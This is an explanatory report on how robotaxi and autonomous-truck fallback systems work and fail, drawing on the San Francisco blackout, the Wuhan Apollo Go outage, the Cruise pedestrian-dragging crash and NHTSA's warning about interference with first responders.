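Power and cooling are hard to separate completely between redundant systems. Zoox connects its two main batteries so that either can supply either motor. This lets the car tolerate more combinations of failures, but it also lets an electrical fault spread from one side to the other, so a failing battery has to disconnect itself. Zoox adds two 12-volt battery packs in case both main batteries fail. Waymo cools its computer through the vehicle's liquid cooling system but doesn't say whether both halves of the computer depend on the same cooling loop. If they do, a leak could overheat both.

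Bad weather can make the car need its backup and also make the backup less likely to work. Heavy spray may degrade the cameras and lidar enough to force the car to pull over, and the backup then has to find the shoulder through the same spray. An estimate based on how often the backup fails on clear days would greatly overstate its chance of success in these conditions.

The usual remedy is to make the channels different as well as separate. Radar works in rain and fog that interfere with cameras and lidar. Zoox's two brake controllers can each work alone, and an electronic parking brake with a separate control system backs them up. A design error in the brake controllers is less likely to affect the parking brake, though neither system will help much on an icy road.

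### When nothing has broken

All these backups need some sign that they should act. ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, including design mistakes. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company's own text reprinted by CleanTechnica, describes how Zoox applies the standard. Its engineers work out how each malfunction could hurt someone and rate how critical it is. They then set requirements for the hardware and software, estimate how many hardware faults the car's diagnostics would catch, and look for single faults that the backups and monitors do not cover.

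ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, such as software that mistakes a flooded underpass for a wet road. Aurora sorts driving situations by whether its engineers know about them and whether the truck can handle them. Ice is a known danger, so Aurora keeps its trucks off icy roads. The difficult dangers are those nobody has thought of. Aurora gives the example of a developer who had never considered that a truck might carry something as long as a windmill blade. Aurora's system has since encountered such loads. Engineers search for these situations through brainstorming, simulation and driving, then improve the system or exclude them from its operational design domain.

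A backup that waits for an error signal does nothing about a functional insufficiency, because the main system makes a mistake without any part failing. Zoox described an example in a 2025 recall filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. When another car edged out of a driveway and then stopped, Zoox's software might, at speeds above 40 mph, make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the lane. It could then plan its path around that predicted movement and respond too late to avoid a collision. The recall describes no broken sensor or failed computer. A second computer with the same software would probably have made the same prediction, so a monitor comparing the two would have detected no disagreement.

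Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its robotaxis in July 2026 after one of them drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software might not detect and respond to such smoke. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. The cause field in the report is blank, but Zoox's remedy was to improve how the software detects smoke, which suggests a functional insufficiency. The report does not record whether the main software or a backup applied the brakes.

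A backup may also fail to respond because it is designed to detect a different kind of event. Another Zoox recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), concerned a car that could start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. Zoox noted that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but that system presumably would not detect a person who had fallen next to a stationary car.

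### Can a simple checker catch the mistake?

Another approach is to have a second system check every action the main one proposes, even when nothing has reported a fault. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex main flight controller and a secondary controller, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within limits the simpler design can handle.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argued that this is harder in a car because interpreting sensor data is more complicated and error-prone than steering. They wanted a checker that is simple enough for engineers to prove its code correct, does not intervene when the road is clear, and intervenes whenever there is real danger. They concluded that a conventional checker is unlikely to meet all three requirements. In snow, a checker that brakes for any nearby lidar reflection will brake for snowflakes, while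 one that ignores nearby reflections until they make up 10% of the total may miss a motorcycle. Telling snow from a motorcycle takes more sophisticated software, which is difficult to verify.

Their solution was to make the main computer supply the evidence. Before driving ahead, it has to submit a certificate containing a selection of lidar points, which the sensor digitally signs so that the computer cannot fabricate them. The computer can leave out points it classifies as snow. The checker tests whether every remaining point is at least a stopping distance away, whether the points span the lane, and whether they are close enough together to leave no gap for an obstacle above a certain size. Each lidar reading shows a clear line from the sensor to whatever reflected the light, so a dense enough set of distant points shows that the way ahead is clear. The checker doesn't need to recognize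 snow. If the main computer misclassifies a branch as snow and leaves out its points, the checker finds a gap and rejects the certificate.

The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with paper confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The checker accepted certificates on a clear path through the confetti. When the researchers deliberately made the main software ignore the cables, the checker rejected the software's certificate. They also proved the checker's code correct, which was feasible because it had only 32 lines, compared with 2,162 for the controller. Most of the controller's lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries, and only 98 assembled the certificate. The comparison is still reasonable because a conventional checker that filtered out snow itself would have needed similar libraries. But these model-car tests are weak evidence about how a full-size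 car would perform in traffic.

The certificate treats a paper bag like a falling rock of the same size, and it can miss an object that is tall but very thin. It would also accept an empty road covered in ice. The checker depends on the lidar and the brakes. A bug that prevents the main computer from producing a good certificate may also stop the car on a clear road, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem when stopping is itself risky. Their method also assumes that the main software can give checkable reasons for its actions, which is difficult for a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking.

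Zoox now uses a different kind of checker on public roads. Its collision checker has its own perception software, assesses the main system's planned path and can intervene if the path is unsafe. This could catch a confident mistake that a health monitor would miss. A Zoox job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026), describes a collision system that combines geometric, interpretable algorithms with deep learning. By the argument in *Certified Control*, Zoox has probably given up some of the simplicity that would let engineers prove the checker correct. The system also uses raw data from the vehicle's own sensors, so smoke could blind both it and the main system if they share those sensors. Waymo also lists independent collision avoidance systems among its backups but doesn't describe how they work.

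### Faults that nobody notices

A backup can fail long before anyone needs it. If a connector in the second braking system corrodes, the car drives normally because the main brakes still work. The fault shows only when the main brakes fail as well. Engineers call this a dormant fault, and it may leave the car with only one working braking system.

The risk depends on how often someone checks the backup. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once in 10,000 driving hours on average, and each check finds any fault present. On average, a fault then goes unnoticed for half the time between checks. If the backup is checked daily, after ten hours of driving, it is out of action about 1 time in 2,000. If it is checked every 300 hours, or about once a month, it is out of action about 1 time in 67. That is fifteen times worse than the 1 in 1,000 assumed earlier for a single channel, before counting any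 other way the backup could fail.

Makers can reduce this risk by using the backup during ordinary driving. Waymo's newer design runs both halves of the computer all the time, so a fault in either is likely to be noticed. Kodiak's controller runs on the safety computer in ordinary driving as well as in a fallback. Zoox has two motion controllers with separate power supplies, and each constantly monitors the other. This also helps when a monitor fails, since a failed monitor can't report faults.

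Some parts of the fallback will go unused for months, because normal driving doesn't test switching from one computer to the other or pulling over with half the usual sensors. A check in the depot might confirm that the second braking system builds up pressure, but not that it can stop the vehicle from 65 mph on a bend. Engineers therefore have to cause failures on purpose, as Kodiak does on test tracks and Aurora has done on public roads. They also have to repeat the tests when the software changes, because an update can break a fallback without affecting normal driving.

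## What happens when remote help is slow or many cars stop at once?

When a car's parts all work but its software cannot decide whether to continue, a second computer does not help, so companies employ remote assistants. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use these assistants. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Markey's office.

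### What the car does while it waits

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the normal case. The car sends a specific request, such as whether it may pass an obstacle, and an assistant replies with advice that the car can use or reject. The assistants do not watch any car continuously. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds to reach an American centre and 250 to reach one abroad.

What the car does if no answer comes matters more than the milliseconds of delay that worry Senator Markey's office. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told the senator that an Aurora truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway, if it gets no answer for any reason. Zoox wrote that its robotaxis can pull over without a connection. It also monitors its assistants' workload and makes fewer robotaxis available if the assistants cannot keep up.

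Waymo wrote in its letter to the senator that the average request is answered within "a matter of seconds", that the car resolves most questions itself before anyone replies, and that a car that loses its connection looks for a place to pull over. The letter does not cover a stopped car that has a good connection but gets no reply. Waymo (2026) described that case to California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. A car that has requested confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits until an assistant handles the request. Waymo did not mention a time limit for this wait.

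A car that stops to wait for remote help is performing a fallback, whatever its maker calls it, because it cannot continue the trip as planned and its software treats standing still as safer than moving. ISO's standard would class a temporary stop inside the operational design domain (ODD) as ordinary driving, which is reasonable for five seconds at a junction but much less so for ten minutes. California's regulator counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that nobody can be certain the help was necessary without reviewing each stop by hand.

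Some companies can also move a stopped car from a distance. Tesla told the senator that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that prompts a car in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

A remote assistant's prompt answer can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Every company in the inquiry claimed that its cars could reject bad advice, but that ability did not prevent this violation.

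### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark, some as early as noon. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may first request confirmation that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

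They worked for the first few hours of this outage too. At about 3 pm Waymo began to recall some cars, but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Cars stopped at dark junctions, some of them in the middle. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to park or return to their depots. Service resumed the next day.

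The published figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent some time in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 pm |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more by those cars in that period |
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day |
| At least 63 | Times that people had to go and retrieve a car |

Some reports mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but only 829 were there. The Voice of San Francisco correctly distinguished stops from cars and pointed out that some cars must have stopped more than once.

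Waymo says the 1,593 stops may include cars held up by ordinary congestion, which was heavy, rather than by dark signals. The 7,000 crossings may include failures, since a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes before crossing it would presumably be counted. Dividing the stops by the crossings therefore does not give a failure rate.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This is good evidence that the cars were not broken. But the figure leaves out how long they were stopped, so it is weak evidence that they did little harm. Even if each of the 1,593 stops had lasted only the two-minute minimum, they would add up to 53 hours. The real total must be higher. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had at first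 also declined to give the number of stops, citing trade secrets.

SFCTA counted at least 63 retrievals, including at least two by first responders. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved two cars. The difference between the counts is trivial. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The most serious consequences were for the emergency services. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars obstructed them directly. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests that it said had left the cars stuck. Since 1 July 2026,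 a state law has required operators to staff a line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

### How a queue of cars builds up

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be enough if each car rarely needs help and requests are spread over the day. Waymo does not publish its request rates, so the example that follows uses invented ones.

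Suppose 20 assistants serve a city and a request takes 30 seconds to handle on average. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day the cars send 20 a minute and almost never wait for a free assistant. At 36 a minute, the average wait is still only 8 seconds. At 39 it is 52 seconds, because requests arrive in bunches and the assistants have hardly any spare time in which to catch up. (These waits come from the standard queueing formula for a large fleet, with random arrivals and handling times that vary.)

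Above 40 a minute, cars join the queue faster than they leave it. With an unlimited supply of cars, the wait would grow for as long as the blackout lasted. In a real fleet it levels off, for an unwelcome reason: a car that is standing at one junction cannot reach the next one and send another request. Let *N* be the number of cars in the area, *T* the minutes that each one drives between requests, and *C* the number of requests that the assistants can answer per minute. The assistants can keep only about *C* × *T* cars moving. Once *N* is larger than that, the number standing still is about

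*N* − *C* × *T*

For 400 cars and 40 answers a minute, this gives:

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute if no car had to stop | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes (normal day) | 20 | about 10 | 30 seconds |
| 8 minutes | 50 | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 100 | 240 | 6 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 200 | 320 | 8 minutes |

The formula does not apply on a normal day, when the assistants have time to spare. If each car drives for four minutes between requests, 240 cars, or 60% of the fleet, are stopped in the road, even though no car has a fault and every assistant is working without a pause. Doubling the staff or halving the number of requests would reduce the number of stopped cars to 80.

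If congestion makes the scenes harder to judge and the average request takes 45 seconds, the 240 stopped cars in the example become about 293 and each stop lasts 11 minutes. Smith suspected a similar problem in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo had given its explanation. He had seen companies with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, and thought these could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. The example also understates delays by assuming that a car leaves as soon as it has its answer. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from that evening. An assistant who clears the rear car in such a jam achieves nothing until someone has cleared the front one, and a system that treats each car separately may not clear the front car first.

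### Did the cars fail, or the company?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that Waymo's handling of the blackout was an "operational management failure." He saw no sign that the cars' software had malfunctioned. The company could not help so many cars at once, and in his view it should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. According to Waymo's timeline, that would have been almost an hour before it did so.

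Sam Cooper, Waymo's program manager for incident response, told the city's supervisors that the company had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. That reason has some merit, and a suspended car still has to park somewhere or return to its depot through the same dark junctions. But suspending service earlier would at least have stopped new trips from adding to the queue.

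Koopman is probably right that the software did what its designers intended. But the failure wasn't purely operational, because they chose to have the car wait at the junction until somebody answered. If the cars had been designed to turn off and park when an answer was late, the same shortage of assistants would have blocked fewer junctions. Koopman's later comment in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) fits the case better. He wrote that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistance are acceptably safe together.

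Smith thinks the problem is how the car is classified. He accepts it as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for help, or reaches a minimal risk condition. He thinks it is arguably Level 3 if it "would simply pause in an active lane" where a human driver would not. A Level 3 car relies on a person to be ready when the system cannot continue. The cars at the dark junctions on 20 December similarly relied on assistants, who were not ready.

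J3016 allows remote assistance at Level 4, and SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition is loose enough to include a stop in a lane. Waymo could fairly defend itself on that wording. Smith has been trying to fix the loose definition with a minimum requirement for the stop, and the blackout supports his case. If "Level 4" covers a car that blocks a junction until a remote assistant is available, a city can learn very little from the label about what will happen in an emergency.

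Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark junctions with fewer requests. The company told the supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added.

In the queueing example, marking a region lengthens the time between requests, which can work as well as hiring more remote staff. But more cars then cross dark junctions without a human check. Waymo introduced those checks for safety, and it has not published evidence that the crossings are as safe without them. Marking a region also helps only in a blackout. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Cars might then send requests about rubble, closed bridges and people in the road, and a map of the power cuts would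 help with few of them.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan. They may have lost contact altogether, whereas Waymo says its cars in San Francisco could reach the company but it was too busy to answer. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began to receive reports at 8:57 pm, and the Wuhan fleet had over 1,000 cars. The usual figure of at least 100 stopped cars comes from a traffic police officer in a video that Reuters cited. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100.

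One passenger told Wang (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026) that his car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close to the car. After about half an hour, he heard a recorded message that attributed the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Another passenger's emergency calls cut off repeatedly, and he dialled customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Police reported no injuries, though Wang mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

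Police made a preliminary judgement that a "system failure" caused the stoppage, and said the investigation was continuing. All more specific explanations come from reporting or opinion. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 数智研究社 states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and that this triggered a strategy of stopping where they were, but gives no source. The recorded message and the simultaneous stops fit this explanation. If the passenger's car drove itself off the carriageway, that fits too, because the car must have been able to drive all along.

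Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. Five months later, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) mentioned the promise but cited no findings, and noted that Baidu had not disclosed the cause of the stoppage or what it had changed. By then Baidu's cars were back in some outlying districts.

If the reported cause is right, the loss of connection was foreseeable and the cars' response to it was badly chosen. A car that can drive itself should not need a distant server to leave a traffic lane. Zhu similarly said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

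The Chinese government reacted more strongly to the Baidu outage than any American authority had to the blackout. It suspended new permits for Level 4 vehicles nationwide and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (Bloomberg, 2026). The pause also applied to Baidu's competitors. Companies could not add cars, begin new tests or expand to other cities, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). The pause lasted until July, when *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was authorising robotaxis again. Momenta, another Chinese company, received a test licence in Shenzhen that month, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026).

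A draft national standard completed in June, after the Wuhan outage, requires a car to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with its own on-board systems, according to 数智研究社. In August, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Zhang, 2026) reported the country's first binding safety rules for such cars. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, links the outage to a proposed road safety law that would set out manufacturers' responsibilities.

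### Why a hundred stops are worse than one, a hundred times over

Suppose each of 1,000 cars spends ten minutes a day stopped in a lane (another invented figure). If the stops are scattered at random, about seven cars are stopped in the city at any moment, and traffic flows around them. If one cause stops all the cars during the same ten minutes, 1,000 are stopped at once. The average stopped time per car is the same in both cases, so a company that tracked only that average would see no difference.

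When many cars stop for the same reason, the stops also last longer. If a company has ten recovery crews and each needs half an hour to reach and move a car, a single stranded car waits half an hour. If 100 cars stop together, the average wait is two and three-quarter hours and the last car waits five. This calculation ignores the time crews lose driving through the jam the stopped cars have caused. The stopped cars can also block detours. An ambulance can usually get around one blocked junction, but not if the next two are also blocked.

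The best place for a car to stop can depend on how long help will take. In the earlier comparison between stopping in a fast lane and driving 300 metres to a shoulder with a failed lidar, it was better to stop in the lane if help would arrive within about 16 minutes. During a fleet-wide failure, help may take hours, so the same car with the same fault should try to reach the shoulder. The car cannot detect a fleet-wide failure by itself. The company would have to tell it that many other cars were stopping too, and cannot do so if a network outage is the shared cause.

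An engineer can therefore test a stop thoroughly on one car, find its risk tolerable and still approve a response that is dangerous when many cars make it together. Unlike a fault that disables both backups inside a car, the single cause here leaves every car working as its makers intended. The danger comes from all of them making the same cautious stop at once. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by automated cars. They want local officials involved because these officials often know a city's weak points best and have the least power over the companies.

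### Allowing remote help only where the car can stop without it

Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle could still stop acceptably if the link dropped. This deals with part of the problem. A robotaxi company can use several mobile networks and avoid areas with poor coverage, but it does not control the masts, which can still fail or become overloaded.

Companies often present remote operation as a way to use cars outside their ODD. The proposal would allow this only where a separate system, whose sole job is to stop the car, would still work. This limit would apply to both remote driving and remote assistance. Stopping is simpler than driving, so that system might still work in roadworks that the main system could not drive through.

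The drawback is that remote help could no longer take a car into places too difficult even for the stopping system. Using a dedicated stopping system also conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which treats the minimal risk manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system. Brettin and colleagues worked through an example on paper and did not test a vehicle, so it is an open question how much harder conditions a dedicated system could handle.

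If a lost connection was the cause in Wuhan, following such a rule should have given Baidu's cars a better option than stopping on an elevated ring road. The rule would have helped less in San Francisco, where cars could get stuck without losing their connection. To cover that case, it would have to treat an answer that comes too late as a lost connection. The rule also applies to each vehicle separately, so a hundred cars could all meet it by relying on the same lay-by, even one with room for only three. A company would still have to work out how many cars could stop there at once.

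## When has the fallback itself caused harm?

Robotaxis have caused harm by standing still in San Francisco and Wuhan, but one caused worse harm by moving after it had stopped. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath.

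Cruise paid Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to reconstruct the crash from the car's recorded data, and filed a partly redacted version of the reconstruction with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined Exponent's timings with those in a law firm's report on how Cruise behaved afterwards.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

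At 9:29 pm the empty robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the lane nearer the kerb. After the light turned green and both cars set off, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The times below count from when the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the robotaxi's lane | 5.5 mph |
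| −5.3 | She leaves that lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
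| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her. People take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, and she was in the lane for only 0.78 seconds. Koopman faults the robotaxi for more than doubling its speed while she was crossing its lane, and he reads California law as requiring a driver to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for that possibility in its planning.

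Exponent wrote that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough. The Nissan had hit her about two seconds before that, so the robotaxi would have had time to slow down if its software had treated a crash in the next lane as a danger.

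The car stopped dragging the woman only because her body was resisting its motion. This resistance made the left rear wheel turn by a different amount from the other three, and the software treated the growing mismatch as a mechanical malfunction and stopped the car. The software never identified the person underneath as the cause. Koopman notes that the pullover might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

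Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. That morning the car had signaled that it needed a camera recalibration, and technicians had completed it before noon. Koopman therefore attributes the crash to functional insufficiencies.

### Three errors after the impact

The software's first error was to place the woman beside the car and record a side collision. It did so because the lidar has a poor view of the area right in front of the bumper and, just before the impact, had only her raised leg in view, bent towards the next lane. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Koopman (2024) infers in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the software's training data had not included legs sticking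 out from under a car.

The software had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian shortly before the impact, but Exponent ruled this out as a reason for what followed. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything other than a vehicle as a person, so the robotaxi was already applying its rules for a collision with a person when it drove off.

The second error was the choice of manoeuvre. If the software had recorded a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. Because it recorded a side collision, it selected an "outermost lane stop", which takes the car to the edge of the road. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, and the software rejected the car's current position as a place to stop.

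Even with a perfect map, the rule that let the car drive off after a side collision was doubtful. A person struck by the side of a car can also end up under its wheels, so correctly identifying a side collision doesn't make it safe to drive off. Cruise may have had a good reason for the rule, but most of the passage about it is blacked out in the public version of Exponent's report.

The third error was that the robotaxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before anyone had checked the scene. It had requested help from Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona but did not wait for an answer. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to notes from a later interview, one of them could "see and hear the bumps".

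Correcting any one of these errors would probably have prevented the dragging, but the corrections would not be equally useful in other crashes. A correct map would protect someone hit in the outermost lane but not someone hit in the lane beside it. Locating impacts more accurately would help only when the car had hit the person head-on. Waiting for a human check could work whatever the software had got wrong, as long as someone answered promptly and noticed the person under the car.

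Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind after any detected collision, even when the public wants the road cleared. He also thinks the car should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone underneath it. If the software loses track of a person who was a few feet away, it should allow for the possibility that the person is still there.

Koopman also objects to developers dismissing scenarios as Cruise staff did when they called this sequence of events "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He considers it quite foreseeable that a car will throw a pedestrian into another lane. He wants remote assistants to call the emergency services whenever they suspect an injury. In this case a bystander called, and he found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had done so. He believes a safety driver could have prevented the dragging.

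Cruise's leaders emphasised that the Nissan's driver, who fled, had caused the crash. The chief executive called it an "extremely rare event" and kept the fleet running, citing the company's overall safety record. According to the law firm's report, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. The Nissan driver's role in starting the sequence doesn't explain why the robotaxi moved again. The five million miles were also poor evidence of how a Cruise car would behave after running someone over, because no Cruise car had injured a pedestrian over that distance.

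A month after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update meant to keep a car stationary after a collision like this one. The update corrects the choice of manoeuvre, but it would not by itself enable the car to detect a person underneath.

Cruise staff did not point out the dragging when they first briefed regulators, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it on the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the chief executive later resigned.

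### Should the car stay or move?

In this crash, the robotaxi should have stayed where it was. In most other cases, engineers want a stopped car out of the traffic lane, because other drivers may hit it and it blocks the traffic behind it. In the months before the crash, San Francisco's emergency crews had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover in response to these complaints. Exponent's redacted report doesn't confirm this, but if he is right, a measure meant to keep lanes clear made this woman's injuries much worse.

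The earlier comparison between stopping in a lane and driving 300 metres to a shoulder left out the chance that someone is under the car. It used invented risks of 2 serious crashes per 100,000 events for each minute in the lane of a slow street, and 20 on a fast road. Let *h* be the chance that a person is trapped, and suppose that moving the car would seriously injure anyone who was. Moving at once then causes 100,000 × *h* serious injuries per 100,000 events. If *L* is the risk that each minute in the lane adds, waiting for a remote check is better as long as the wait in minutes is shorter than

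100,000 × *h* / *L*

| Chance that someone is trapped (invented) | Longest worthwhile wait, slow street | Longest worthwhile wait, fast road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |

If a robotaxi hits something that might be a person on a city street, waiting a minute or so does almost no harm compared with moving while someone is trapped. After two cars scrape each other on a motorway, a trapped pedestrian is very unlikely, so the car should leave the lane quickly. The calculation assumes that a remote assistant would always notice the person, and it ignores the harm done by blocking the road. During the San Francisco blackout, requiring every car to wait for a remote assistant would have left many cars stopped in the road.

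Repositioning a stopped car can injure someone underneath even at the European Union's limit of 6 km/h, which is about half the top speed at which the Cruise car dragged the woman. Rescuers may also need the car to stay still. In the Cruise case, they arrived about eight minutes after the crash and used the robotaxi's voice link to ask Cruise's assistants not to move it while they freed her.

### Getting in the way of first responders

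Rescuers more often need the car to move. In an open letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) warned of "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that the agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

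Morrison named no company and gave no dates or number of incidents. Local reporting provides some of this detail. DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, described police video of a deputy constable who had to drive an empty Waymo car out of emergency crews' way after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. The ambulance delayed in the San Francisco blackout is another example. These cases show that the problem is real and serious, but not how often it occurs per trip or per emergency.

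The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggests that the details point to Waymo. That may be right, but Waymo has the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, so it would probably have the most incidents even if its cars were no worse than other companies'.

NHTSA's list combines two problems that need different remedies. A car that drives past flares into a fire scene has failed to detect that it should stop or turn away, so its fallback may never have started. The other problem is stopping in a bad place, such as across a fire engine's path, which a car may do even after detecting the emergency. Making cars more cautious could reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

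Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", rejecting the kind of defence that Cruise had used. He told developers to put resources into the problem immediately and threatened enforcement against those that did not deal with significant safety concerns. But his letter set no standard for how a car must behave near an ambulance or a fire.

It also set a less definite deadline than some coverage suggested. NHTSA promised to schedule meetings "by month's end" to hear companies' solutions and did not ask for written replies, whereas The Next Web reported that companies had to present solutions by the end of July. A week later, Morrison said the meetings would take place in the coming weeks, according to Transport Topics (2026). A company could therefore answer in private, without publicly committing to a change that outsiders could check. Zoox's recall that month,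 after one of its robotaxis drove into a smoke-filled fire scene, did address one item on NHTSA's list.

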